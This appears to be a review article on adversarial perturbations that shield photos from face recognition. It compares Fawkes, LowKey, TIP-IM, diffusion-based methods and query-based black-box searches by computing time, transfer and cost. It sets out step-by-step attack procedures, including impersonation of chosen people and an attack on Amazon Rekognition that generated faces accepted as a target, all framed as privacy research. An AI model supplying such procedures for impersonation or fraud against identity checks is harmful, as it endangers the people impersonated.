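# Protecting photos from face recognition with adversarial perturbations: computing cost, transfer between models, and difficulty for ordinary users

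## How face recognition works and what a protected photo must do

Face recognition software identifies people by comparing the face in a new photo with stored photos. Anyone who posts photos online may be in those stored photos. Clearview AI sells face searches to governments, and PimEyes runs a face search engine open to the public. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) reported in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, that each company had copied more than three billion images from social media without the knowledge of the people in them.

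A person can alter each photo slightly before posting it, so that friends see much the same picture but the software no longer finds the match. This change to the pixels, called an adversarial perturbation, works because neural networks react to faint patterns that people overlook. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presented an early tool of this kind, and *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) presented one that runs on a web page. Researchers have since tried to reduce the computation needed, make the perturbation harder to see and, above all, make it work on software that the person cannot inspect.

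### From a posted photo to a match

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photo under her own name and a face search company copies it. The company's software first runs a detector, a neural network that finds the face in the picture. In the next step, alignment, it estimates five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth) and works out the rotation, scaling and shift that bring them closest to fixed positions in a template. It then crops the face to a small square, 112 by 112 pixels for many models. This removes everything outside the crop and reduces a phone photo of several million pixels to about 12,500. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, know of no deployed system that skips these steps.

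A second neural network turns the crop into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. During training, this network learns to give similar embeddings to photos of the same person and dissimilar embeddings to photos of different people. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) identifies ArcFace as the model that researchers in this area use most. Its training enforces a minimum angle between the embeddings of different people. Wenger and colleagues point out that many operators license a finished network because training one takes millions of labelled faces. The network and the preparatory steps together make up a recognizer.

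The company stores the embedding with the woman's name in its gallery, the collection of stored photos with known identities. Months later somebody photographs her in the street and submits the snapshot, called the probe. The probe goes through the same steps, and the recognizer looks for the gallery embeddings closest to the probe's embedding. Searching a whole gallery for a name is called identification. Verification means checking whether two given photos show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks.

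### Similarity and threshold

Many recognizers measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two faces count as the same person when their similarity exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets according to how many errors they will tolerate. Parlayıcı and colleagues took 500 photos, treated all 124,750 possible pairs as pairs of strangers, and set the threshold so that 1% of the pairs exceeded it, which is a false-accept rate of 1%. On aligned faces, the threshold was 0.179 for the IR152 model and 0.467 for FaceNet, so a similarity of 0.3 is a match on IR152 but well below the threshold on FaceNet.

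A false-accept rate of 1% is also far too high for searching a large gallery. A probe compared against 10,000 strangers would match about 100 of them on average. An operator with a large gallery therefore needs either a stricter threshold or a person to review a ranked list of candidates.

A small example with invented numbers shows what a perturbation has to achieve. Each embedding is a vector of length 1 with only three entries, and the threshold is 0.30.

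- The street snapshot has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the holiday photo (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the recognizer reports a match.
- The woman perturbs the holiday photo before posting it, and its embedding becomes (0.28, 0, 0.96). The similarity with the snapshot falls to 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.17, and the match disappears.
- A man elsewhere in the gallery has the embedding (−0.6, 0, 0.8). His similarity with the holiday photo was 0 before the change and is now 0.60, so the recognizer would take the photo for one of him.

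### The protector's problem

Write x for the original photo, δ for the perturbation, A for detection, alignment and cropping, f for the network that computes the embedding, and D for the distance between two embeddings. The person protecting the photo wants to

maximise D( f(A(x + δ)), f(A(x)) ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight steps. Changes that small are hard to see, but a crop of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 colour values, and the calculation can adjust each one separately.

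Published methods vary both halves of the formula. Shan and colleagues limit a score of visible difference instead of the individual pixels. They also move the embedding towards that of a very dissimilar person, because a fixed target makes the search faster and avoids extreme embeddings that an operator could spot as anomalies. Cherepanova and colleagues replace the hard limit with a penalty for visible change, which they subtract from the quantity they maximise. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, reward both closeness to a chosen other face and distance from the original.

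The formula measures distance from the original photo, but the protected photo needs to be far from every other photo of the same person, including ones the protector has never seen. Yang and colleagues justify the substitution by pointing out that recognizers place embeddings of one person close together, so a photo that has moved far from its original has probably moved away from the others too.

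A harder difficulty is that the protector rarely has full access to f, the recognizer. White-box access lets the protector calculate directly on the recognizer, while black-box access hides its inner workings. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a gray-box case, in which the protector knows some shared component, such as a publicly available network. A person posting a photo almost always has only black-box access, and usually cannot even submit test photos. The protector therefore calculates the perturbation on a surrogate model, a recognizer that is available, and hopes that it also works on the target model, the one that will process the photo. A perturbation transfers if it works on a model that was not used to calculate it. Of 30 proposals that Wenger and colleagues reviewed, seven assumed white-box access, and only 12 were tested against a real recognition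 service.

### Corrupting training and preventing lookup

How well a displaced embedding protects someone depends on how the operator uses the copied photo. Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes against an operator who trains a model on the photos, with one class per person. If all the woman's posted photos have embeddings near those of some actor, the model associates her name with that region. An unaltered street photo of her has an embedding near her real ones, so the model gives it the name of whoever else is nearest. The actor need not be in the model, but other people must be. In one experiment, the protection succeeded 68% of the time when the model included two people and more than 99% of the time when it included more than six.

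Cherepanova and colleagues objected that high-performance systems do not train on each individual. These systems use a finished network to find the nearest gallery photo, and LowKey aims to make that lookup fail by shifting the gallery photo's embedding. In their tests, Amazon's recognition service recognised 93.7% of clean probes when the gallery photos were unprotected, 77.5% when Fawkes had altered them and 0.6% when LowKey had. Shan and colleagues had reported that Fawkes gave complete protection on an Amazon service, in a test with 50 uploaded photos of one person. Fawkes's mistaken assumption about training cannot fully explain the weaker result, because Microsoft's service does update its model on the uploaded gallery and still recognised 74.2% of the probes under Fawkes, against 0.1% under LowKey. These percentages come from LowKey's own developers, who ran Fawkes from its published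 code at its highest setting.

Some research still tries to protect photos by disrupting the training of face recognition models. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) assumes an operator who trains a classifier on scraped photos of 25 people, and measures protection by how far the classifier's accuracy on clean photos falls towards 4%, the accuracy of random guessing. This approach is much less promising against the general-purpose network behind a large service, because one person contributes only a handful of the millions of training photos.

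A nearest-neighbour search needs only one good match, so if the gallery contains a single unprotected photo of the woman, the search can identify her however well she has altered the others.

A posted photo can also become the probe, when somebody finds it on an anonymous profile and submits it to a search. The gallery may then contain many clean photos of the same person, and the perturbed probe must not match any of them. Yang and colleagues study this case.

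### When a photo counts as protected

In the invented example, the perturbed photo stopped matching its owner, which is called dodging, and began to match someone else. This second effect is called impersonation if the protector chose that person in advance. Neither effect implies the other. Suppose the photo's similarity to the woman's own snapshot had fallen only to 0.35, while its similarity to the man's had risen to 0.60. He would be the best match, but she would still be in second place, above the threshold. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) warns that an operator who reads the two best matches can then identify the owner. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found that most photos that succeeded at impersonation under black-box conditions failed at dodging.

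Yang and colleagues nevertheless have a reason to choose which identity a photo resembles. If the photo instead matches an arbitrary face, it may expose a real stranger to a false match, which a consenting or computer-generated target would avoid. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) argues that letting users pick whom they resemble invites abuse. Privacy depends on dodging, which an impersonation success rate alone does not show.

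Studies report a protection success rate, the share of cases in which recognition fails, but they define failure differently. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate in two ways, one for identification and one for verification.

| Study | Use of the altered photo | Protection succeeds when |
|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | training data | the trained model gives a clean photo of the person a wrong name |
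| Cherepanova and colleagues | gallery | the person is absent from the 1 (or 50) gallery photos closest to a clean probe |
| Yang and colleagues | probe | the closest 1 (or 5) gallery photos do not show the person; or, for impersonation, at least one shows a chosen target |
| Yahn and colleagues | probe | the closest 1 (or 5) gallery photos do not show the person; or, for verification, the face passes for a different identity |
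| Parlayıcı and colleagues | comparison with its own original | similarity is below the threshold, or the detector finds no face |

How success is measured can decide whether a method looks good. Yang and colleagues computed perturbations on ArcFace and tested them on another model, CosFace. The closest gallery photo showed someone other than the owner in 84.0% of cases and one of the chosen targets in 11.4%. The dodging rate fell to 73.8% when the owner had to be absent from all five closest photos.

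### What an ordinary person lacks

Research groups run these calculations on graphics processors, chips that do many multiplications at once. Shan and colleagues assumed that a personal laptop would be enough. Yahn and colleagues consider the work too demanding for a typical consumer device, and even a graphics processor can take tens of seconds per photo. A server can do the work instead, but the person must first send unprotected photos to somebody else.

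The need for technical training is another obstacle. Cherepanova and colleagues doubted that regular social media users would install a program from a code repository, so they built a web page. But a simple interface doesn't give users access to the operator's model. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) observe in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that people who perturb their photos therefore cannot tell whether it worked. They worry that some will post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

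The same study raises the most serious objection to using perturbations to spoil a gallery or a training set. Once an operator has copied a photo, its perturbation is fixed, but the operator can keep changing recognizers. Faces change slowly enough that a model that has seen someone at 20 can recognise them at 30, so a copied photo stays useful for years and its perturbation has to defeat every recognizer that appears in that time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that Fawkes, released in July 2020, was ineffective against a model published the following March. LowKey failed against a recognizer they built from CLIP, a general image model released in the same month as LowKey.

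The order of moves is better for someone whose photo serves only as a probe, because the operator's recognizer is already in place and the person can adapt to it. But anyone who keeps a copy of the photo can search again later with a better recognizer. Protecting new photos also does nothing for the clean photos already online. *FoggySight* (2020) notes that people can control what they upload from now on, but cannot modify photos that a search service has already scraped or snapshots that others submit to it.

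## Computing a separate perturbation for each photo

Fawkes, LowKey and many later tools compute a new perturbation for every photo, an approach called per-image optimisation. The program makes a tiny change that moves the photo's embedding in the desired direction, checks the result, and repeats this dozens or hundreds of times. Every repetition runs at least one large neural network. Published times, all measured on graphics processors, range from about 15 seconds to almost two minutes per photo.

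### The gradient loop

The program has to find out how each of the 37,632 colour values in a face crop affects the embedding. Changing them one at a time would take 37,632 runs of the network for a single small step. Backpropagation gets the same information with far less computation. The network first computes the embedding as usual, in a forward pass. A backward pass then works through the layers in reverse and calculates how quickly the distance would grow if each colour value rose slightly. It does this for all the values at once, and the results together are called the gradient. A backward pass takes about as much work as a forward pass, or somewhat more. It also requires the network's internal weights, so the program works on a surrogate.

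One round of the loop has five steps:

1. Align and crop the current version of the photo, and run the surrogate to get its embedding.
2. Measure the distance between this embedding and the original photo's embedding.
3. Run the backward pass to get the gradient for every colour value.
4. Raise each value by a small fixed amount if its gradient is positive, and lower it by the same amount if its gradient is negative.
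5. Clip the result. Any value that has moved beyond the perturbation budget returns to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the range from 0 to 255 returns to that range.

In the notation used above, with xₜ for the photo after t rounds and α for the step size, this is

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign( ∇D( f(A(xₜ)), f(A(x)) ) ) ).

Here ∇D is the gradient, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. To move the photo's embedding towards another person's, the program instead measures the distance between the two embeddings and subtracts the step.

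Yang and colleagues ran 50 rounds with a step of 1.5 and a budget of 12. A colour value that starts at 120 and has a positive gradient in every round rises by 1.5 per round and reaches 132 after eight rounds. Clipping keeps it there for the remaining 42. If a value's gradient changes sign, the value starts moving in the opposite direction.

The loop uses only the sign of each gradient value because the budget sets the same maximum change for every colour value. For small changes, the distance grows by approximately g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where gᵢ is the gradient for one colour value and δᵢ is its change. This sum is largest when each value moves the full amount in the direction that increases the distance, however small its own contribution. If moving one colour value by one step lowered the similarity by an average of just 0.000002, adding up the effects of moving all 37,632 values by 12 steps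 would give a drop of 0.90. The real effects do not simply add, because the gradient changes as the photo changes. The program therefore takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

The loop starts with the unaltered photo, which is at distance zero from itself. This is the minimum distance, so the gradient is zero and the formula would leave the photo unchanged. Adding a little random noise first solves this, and so does moving the photo's embedding toward another person's instead.

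Fifty rounds on one surrogate take 50 forward and 50 backward passes for each photo. Many methods use three surrogates at once, in the hope that a change that misleads all three will also mislead an unknown model. Each surrogate has to process the photo separately, so 50 rounds take 150 forward and 150 backward passes.

### Fawkes, LowKey and TIP-IM

To choose the dissimilar person whose embedding the photo should approach, Fawkes first draws a random set of people from a public photo collection and averages the embeddings of each. It then picks the person whose average is farthest from the user's photos, judged by whichever of those photos is closest. Shan and colleagues pair each of the user's photos with a random photo x_T of this person and look for the perturbation δ that minimises

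D( f(x + δ), f(x_T) ) + λ · max( V(δ) − ρ, 0 ).

V is a score of visible difference based on local brightness, contrast and structure, and ρ is its limit, which Shan and colleagues set to 0.007 in most of their experiments. The second term is zero when the score is within the limit and grows above it at a rate set by λ. Fawkes uses Adam, a standard optimisation procedure that adapts the step for each value to its recent gradients, instead of taking fixed signed steps. Shan and colleagues ran it for 1,000 iterations per photo.

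LowKey pushes the embedding away from the original without aiming at anyone. It uses four surrogates, all with 152 layers, and each one processes two versions of the altered photo x′: the photo itself and a blurred copy B(x′). The program maximises

(1/8) · Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(B(x′)))‖² ] / ‖fᵢ(A(x))‖ − 0.05 · LPIPS(x, x′),

where the sum runs over the four surrogates. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look by comparing them inside a further neural network, one trained on everyday images. Cherepanova and colleagues included the blurred copy so that the protection would survive smoothing. It also gets the loop started, because a blurred photo already has a slightly different embedding from the original. With two versions and four surrogates, 50 rounds take 400 forward and 400 backward passes, before counting the LPIPS network.

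TIP-IM, the method of Yang and colleagues, moves a photo's embedding away from its owner's and towards that of any one of ten other people. In every round, the program calculates a separate gradient for each of the ten and makes ten candidate photos. It embeds them all and keeps the one whose distance from the owner most exceeds its distance from the nearest of the ten people. The target can therefore change from round to round. With the single surrogate that Yang and colleagues used, 50 rounds take about 500 forward and 500 backward passes. Three surrogates would take 1,500 of each.

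| | Fawkes | LowKey | TIP-IM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the embedding | towards one dissimilar person | away from the original | away from the original and towards one of ten people |
| Limit on the change | visible-difference score | penalty for visible change | 12/255 per colour value |
| Rounds | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Surrogates | 1 | 4, each run on two versions | 1 |
| Forward and backward passes | about 1,000 of each | about 400 of each | about 500 of each |

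Yang and colleagues describe the extra time for targeting several people as slight. That is plausible on a graphics processor, which can process ten candidates at once, but a weaker processor would have to do much of the work sequentially. The benefit is also larger for impersonation than for dodging. They compared TIP-IM with DIM, which targets a single person, using ArcFace as the surrogate and testing on five other models. TIP-IM raised impersonation rates considerably, for example from 16.8% to 69.8% on MobileFace, while dodging rates rose by only about 6 to 12 percentage points.

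TIP-IM is also harder to use with a single photo. To keep the results natural, it compares a batch of altered photos with a batch of real ones, and Yang and colleagues set the batch size to 50. A person with one photo has to fill the batch with rotated or brightened copies, or with unrelated pictures. The program can run without this comparison, but the altered photo then looks somewhat less natural.

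Running fewer rounds would save a proportional amount of time, but the photos would be less protected. Cherepanova and colleagues tested this on full-size photos of ten people. When the gallery was unprotected, Amazon's service returned the right person as the closest match for 89.0% of probes. This fell to 63.0% after 10 rounds of LowKey, 34.0% after 20, 20.5% after 30 and 11.0% after 50. Later rounds prevent fewer matches than early ones, but they still help, particularly against an operator who checks more than the closest match. Even after 50 rounds, the right person was among the 50 closest photos for 32.5% of probes. LowKey sets no fixed limit on how much a photo can change, so more rounds also allow a larger change, and the test does not separate the effect of the extra rounds from that of the larger change.

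Fawkes may be able to save more computation. In an experiment on avoiding detection, Shan and colleagues stopped the calculation once the distance to the other person's embedding had shrunk to 20% of its starting value. Protection remained at 100%, although the operator in this experiment used the same network as the protector. They did not report how many of the 1,000 iterations this saved, but stopping early would avoid running all of them on easy photos.

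### Searching the latent space of an image generator

Some newer methods alter the photo by way of a generative model, a network that produces images. The aim is a better-looking result, since a face generator tends to produce plausible faces rather than visible noise. A generator builds each image from a latent code, a list or grid of numbers that determines what the image shows. The program finds a code that reproduces the photo and then runs the gradient loop on the code instead of the pixels:

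zₜ₊₁ = clip( zₜ − α · sign( ∇D( f(g(zₜ)), f(y) ) ) ).

Here z is the code, g is the generator, and y is a photo of the person the result should resemble. In every round, the generator now has to turn the code into an image before the surrogate can compute an embedding. The backward pass is also longer, because it continues from the pixels through the generator to the code.

The amount of added computation depends on the generator. CLIP2Protect, which Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar published in 2023, searches the latent space of StyleGAN and adds make-up according to a written description. StyleGAN produces a face in a single pass. Diffusion models, which most later methods use, start from noise and remove it in many steps, each requiring a pass through a large network.

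*DiffProtect* (Liu, Lau and Chellappa, 2023) uses a diffusion model that splits a face into two codes, one for its general features and one for fine detail. It adjusts the first code over 50 rounds and allows each entry to change by at most 0.03. Fully decoding the image takes 100 steps, so doing this in every round would take 5,000 passes through the diffusion network. To save time and memory, the method uses only five decoding steps per round. Encoding the photo at the start and producing the final image take 100 steps each, so the total is 450 forward passes, plus the backward passes.

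A faster version, which estimates the image from one decoding step per round, took 18.9 seconds per photo instead of 36.4. The time fell by about half rather than by four fifths, presumably because the encoding at the start and the decoding at the end stay the same. The faster version was also less effective, with an impersonation rate of 68.4% instead of 78.4% on the target model IRSE50 and 72.1% instead of 77.9% on MobileFace.

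Running fewer rounds might be a better way to save time. In a separate test on MobileFace with a smaller limit on the code, Liu and colleagues reached 63.1% with 50 rounds, 60.5% with ten and 47.3% with two. They use larger steps when there are fewer rounds, so ten rounds can still reach the limit. Ten rounds with five decoding steps each need as many decoding steps as 50 rounds with one, and cutting from 50 rounds to ten lowered the result by only 2.6 percentage points in this test. The two comparisons used different settings, so fewer rounds are worth trying but not proven to be better.

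Diffusion models also hinder the search because they are trained on clean images to remove noise, and they treat part of the adversarial change as noise and remove it too. In *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, Salar, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this. They use a model that works on a compressed version of the image, which reduces the computation per step, and they alter this compressed version only three steps before the image is finished. Before the search, they adjust the network input that normally represents an empty text prompt until the network reproduces the photo's details faithfully. They then run 35 rounds, each of which takes three denoising steps, converts the result to pixels and runs three surrogates.

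This takes about 15 seconds per photo. Salar and colleagues also tried altering the code at each of the three steps instead of adjusting the extra input. This increased the time to 23 seconds, or 40 seconds when they began five steps before the end. With three steps, impersonation on MobileFace improved from 91.57% to 93.37%, but the images became less natural by a standard measure. For most people, such a small gain would hardly justify waiting about 50% longer.

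*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines protection with photo editing, for users who already want to add glasses or change their hair colour. It uses FLUX.1-dev, a far larger generator with about 12 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training). The program takes 25 steps to find the code for the photo and 25 to generate the edited version. It makes adversarial changes only during the last five steps, with ten updates in each. Each update converts the current code to pixels and runs three surrogates, but does not rerun the whole generator. The surrogates therefore do as much work as in an ordinary loop with 50 rounds. Most of the extra computation comes from the generator and the repeated conversion to pixels, and much of it would be needed for the edit alone. Wang and colleagues used an RTX A6000, a professional graphics processor, and gave no time per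 photo.

### How long one photo takes

Cherepanova and colleagues processed full-size photos one at a time on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor, and measured an average of 32 seconds per photo for LowKey and 54 for Fawkes. The difference is consistent with LowKey's smaller number of passes, although its networks are deeper. The LowKey website, which does the calculation on its own server, lists a typical processing time of about 30 seconds, with longer waits at busy times.

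In *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition*, Chow, Hu and colleagues (2024) report a much higher figure, 105.12 seconds per face, for TIP-IM and Fawkes with graphics processors. Salar and colleagues timed three latent-space methods on an RTX 4090, a newer and much faster card.

| Method | Time per photo | Hardware | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM and Fawkes | 105.12 s | graphics processor, model not given for this test | Chow and colleagues |
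| Fawkes | 54 s | RTX 2080 Ti | Cherepanova and colleagues |
| LowKey | 32 s | RTX 2080 Ti | Cherepanova and colleagues |
| LowKey | about 30 s | the website's server | LowKey |
| DiffProtect | 36.4 s | server with eight RTX A5000 cards | Liu and colleagues |
| DiffProtect, faster version | 18.9 s | server with eight RTX A5000 cards | Liu and colleagues |
| CLIP2Protect | about 30 s | RTX 4090 | Salar and colleagues |
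| DiffProtect | about 19 s | RTX 4090 | Salar and colleagues |
| Method of Salar and colleagues | about 15 s | RTX 4090 | Salar and colleagues |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different set-ups. The latent-space methods had shorter times than Fawkes but ran on newer hardware. Image sizes also differ, since DiffProtect's generator works at 256 by 256 pixels, while LowKey alters the full-size photo. Times for the same method vary between studies too. Fawkes takes 54 seconds in one study and 105 in another, and DiffProtect takes 36 seconds in one and 19 in another. The newer card could explain the difference for DiffProtect, or Salar and colleagues may have timed its faster version.

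The figure of 105.12 seconds needs particular caution. Chow and colleagues give it for two algorithms that do quite different work, so it is unlikely to be an exact measurement of each. They also compare it with their own method, which reuses one mask for all of a person's photos and applies it in 0.0076 seconds. The other comparisons come from researchers with an interest in the result too. Cherepanova and colleagues found their own tool faster than Fawkes, and Salar and colleagues found theirs faster than the two other methods that search separately for each photo.

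None of these times was measured on a phone or on a laptop without a graphics processor, and Shan and colleagues give no running time for the laptops they had in mind. An ordinary processor would be slower, by an amount that depends on the machine. On a processor a tenth as fast as the RTX 2080 Ti, LowKey would need more than five minutes per photo.

### Protecting an album

Suppose the woman from the earlier example wants to protect 500 photos. The calculation takes 14.6 hours at 105.12 seconds per photo, 4.2 hours at 30 seconds, and 2.1 hours at 15 seconds. On the hypothetical processor that is a tenth as fast, LowKey would take about 44 hours.

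A good graphics card can process the album in one night without supervision. The total time might even be lower than these figures suggest, because Cherepanova and colleagues deliberately timed one photo at a time. Photos do not depend on one another, so a card with enough memory can process several together. Group photos would take longer, since the figure from Chow and colleagues is for one face, and protecting three people in a picture separately would take three calculations.

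Waiting is probably more of a nuisance for everyday posting. Someone sharing a picture from a party has to wait half a minute or longer before each upload. People who find this tedious will skip some photos, and a single unperturbed photo in the gallery can be enough for a match, even if the perturbations on the others are good. The wait also discourages experiments, because if a perturbation is too visible, trying a weaker setting means running the whole calculation again.

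### Memory, downloads and remote servers

A program that calculates perturbations on the user's device has to store the surrogates there. Yang and colleagues list 43.8 million parameters for their ArcFace model, which is a download of about 175 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. A tool with several surrogates needs several such files. That is manageable on a laptop but large for a phone app that only protects photos. FLUX.1-dev is far too large for most personal devices, because its 12 billion parameters alone take up about 24 gigabytes even at two bytes each.

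Computing a perturbation also needs more working memory than ordinary face recognition. A recognizer can discard the results of one layer as soon as the next layer has used them, but a program that runs a backward pass normally has to keep them until that pass is finished. If the calculation includes a diffusion model, the program also has to keep the results of every denoising step. Liu and colleagues give memory as well as time as a reason for using only five steps. A device can therefore have enough memory to run a face recognition model but not enough to compute a perturbation against it.

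A small surrogate would ease all of these problems. MobileFace, a network designed for phones, has 1.2 million parameters, which take up less than five megabytes at four bytes each. Yang and colleagues computed perturbations on MobileFace and on ArcFace and tested both sets on SphereFace, FaceNet and CosFace. On average, the closest gallery photo showed someone other than the owner in 80.5% of cases with MobileFace as the surrogate and 80.9% with ArcFace. MobileFace thus did practically as well in this test with about one thirty-sixth of the parameters. However, the MobileFace perturbations were less effective against ArcFace itself, where they worked in 68.6% of cases, and Cherepanova and colleagues found that perturbations computed on deeper networks generally worked better on other models. For a tool that runs on a phone, a small surrogate still seems a more promising starting point than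 an image generator.

Users of LowKey's website don't have to download anything or compute the perturbation themselves, but they do have to upload their unprotected photos. The server stores the photos and users' email addresses until it has processed the photos. According to the website, it then deletes both immediately, but users cannot check this. An email address often contains a name, so anyone who broke into the server before the deletion could obtain an unprotected photo of someone's face along with their name.

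Sending the unaltered photo to a university server adds little risk for someone who would have posted it publicly anyway, but it creates a new risk if the photo would otherwise have stayed private.

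## Tuning a photo by querying the recognition service

A program can also find a perturbation by query-based search, without running a face recognition model itself. It submits an altered photo to the service the person wants to mislead, reads the result, changes the photo slightly and submits it again. The service does the heavy computation, so an ordinary phone could handle the rest. The perturbation doesn't have to transfer from another model, because the program tests every version on the target model. But the person needs access to the service and usually pays for each query.

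### Scores and match-or-no-match answers

The number of queries depends heavily on what the service returns. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a recognition service called Rekognition. Its CompareFaces operation compares the face in one picture with each face in a second picture, as AWS's *Comparing faces in images* explains. It returns similarity scores of up to 100, which the program can use to check whether a change helped even when the photos still match.

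*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed forehead patch designed using only similarity scores. The program starts with a blank patch. In each round, it uses about 32 queries to try random soft-edged blobs, then keeps the one that lowers the similarity score most and builds on it in the next round. Making an effective patch took about 10,000 queries to an ArcFace model.

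Other systems reveal only whether two photos match. If a change lowers the score from 95 to 85 and the threshold is 80, the answer is still "match", with no sign that the change helped. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that commercial services typically return only labels, but their work is mainly on object recognition. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking High Confidence* that commercial face recognition services typically return scores. An app built on a service that returns scores can still hide them from its users.

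### An evolutionary search

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) presents a search that needs only match-or-no-match answers. It starts with a picture that already avoids a match but looks nothing like the photo, then gradually makes it more like the photo. Starting from the photo itself would not work, because small random changes almost never alter the answer.

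To stop a photo matching its owner, the program starts with random noise. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw a random change z on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 points with three colours each. This gives 6,075 numbers instead of the 37,632 in a face crop. Set all but a twentieth of them to zero.
2. Enlarge z to the size of the crop by interpolating between the grid points.
3. Add a small step towards the original photo, μ(x − x̃), where x is the photo and x̃ is the current picture.
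4. Submit the result. If the service still reports no match and the new picture is closer to the photo than x̃, it replaces x̃. Otherwise, discard it.
5. After a success, adjust the sampling so that similar changes become more likely.

The third step is essential because a random change in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction of the photo, so it hardly ever brings the picture closer. Dong and colleagues proved that without this step, the number of attempts per success would grow with the square of the number of dimensions. They multiply μ by exp(P − 1/5), where P is the share of recent attempts that succeeded, so the steps become longer when more than a fifth succeed and shorter when fewer do.

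To adjust the sampling, the program keeps a variance cᵢ for each of the 6,075 numbers and a running record pᵢ of the successful changes:

pᵢ ← 0.99 pᵢ + 0.141 zᵢ/σ, and then cᵢ ← 0.999 cᵢ + 0.001 pᵢ².

Here σ is the overall size of the random changes, which the program sets to 1% of the remaining distance to the photo. A number with a high variance receives larger changes and is more likely to be among the 5% that the program keeps. The search therefore concentrates on the parts of the face where changes have worked before.

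Dong and colleagues tested the search against ArcFace on 500 pairs of photos, each pair showing one person. They reported the mean squared error, which the table converts to a typical change (the root mean square) on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Queries | Evolutionary search | Boundary attack, an earlier method based on a random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 39.5 |
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 32.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 9.9 |
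| 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In the examples they show, the change was no longer visible after 2,000 queries. Dong and colleagues also tested Tencent's commercial face comparison service, trying to make ten photos match a different person with at most 10,000 queries each. The service returned a score, but the search used it only to check whether it exceeded a threshold of 90. The typical change was 12.9, compared with about 1.6 for the same task on ArcFace, so the commercial service was much harder to mislead. Ten photos are a small sample, and the test did not cover dodging.

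*QEBA* (2020) applied a similar approach to the comparison service of Face++, another commercial provider. In its pictures from an older search method, which ran out of queries too early, the face has two pairs of eyes because parts of the starting picture are still visible.

### Query counts in recent work

A search needs fewer queries if it can stop at the first success within a fixed perturbation budget than if it must make the change as small as possible. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, used a budget of about 13/255 against an object classifier. They succeeded on 66% of the photos within 100 queries and on 97.5% within 1,000. On four commercial image-labelling services, they succeeded on between 75% and 100% of the photos, and the successful searches took about 20 queries on average.

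Faces probably need more queries than objects, because a protected photo has to stop resembling its owner, while a classifier makes a mistake if it just confuses two similar dog breeds. Object classifiers also take many more queries to fool when the change to the image must be very small. Khine and colleagues report almost no measurable difference from the original image after 5,000 queries.

Kim and colleagues needed only 100 queries per person on Amazon Rekognition, compared with 4,000 to 300,000 for most earlier methods that relied on scores. They submitted 100 fixed face pictures and compared each one with the target person's stored photo. Each score gave an approximate equation for the position of the stored photo's embedding. Their program solved the equations together and generated a face with the resulting embedding. Amazon's service accepted the generated face as the target person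 in 92.8% of cases at a threshold of 99. Because this method generates a new picture, 100 queries is not a realistic estimate for slightly altering an existing photo. It does show how much information the scores contain, which a search that ignores them doesn't use.

### The cost of a photo and an album

AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists $0.001 per image for the first million images a month and $0.0008 for the next four million. Each comparison counts as one image in the table, which is based on the person processing the whole album within a month.

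| Queries per photo | Basis for the number | One photo | 500 photos | 500 photos at 25 queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | enough for 66% of object photos | $0.10 | $50 | 33 minutes |
| 1,000 | enough for 97.5% of object photos | $1 | $500 | 5.6 hours |
| 2,000 | no visible change in Dong and colleagues' ArcFace examples | $2 | $1,000 | 11 hours |
| 10,000 | limit in the Tencent test; forehead patch | $10 | $4,200 | 56 hours |

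At the upper end, querying costs more than buying a good graphics card and using a surrogate. New AWS customers can receive up to $200 in credits, enough for 200,000 comparisons, or 100 photos at 2,000 queries each. *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (2021) also listed $1 per 1,000 calls for Amazon. Prices have hardly changed since then, so any savings have to come from needing fewer queries.

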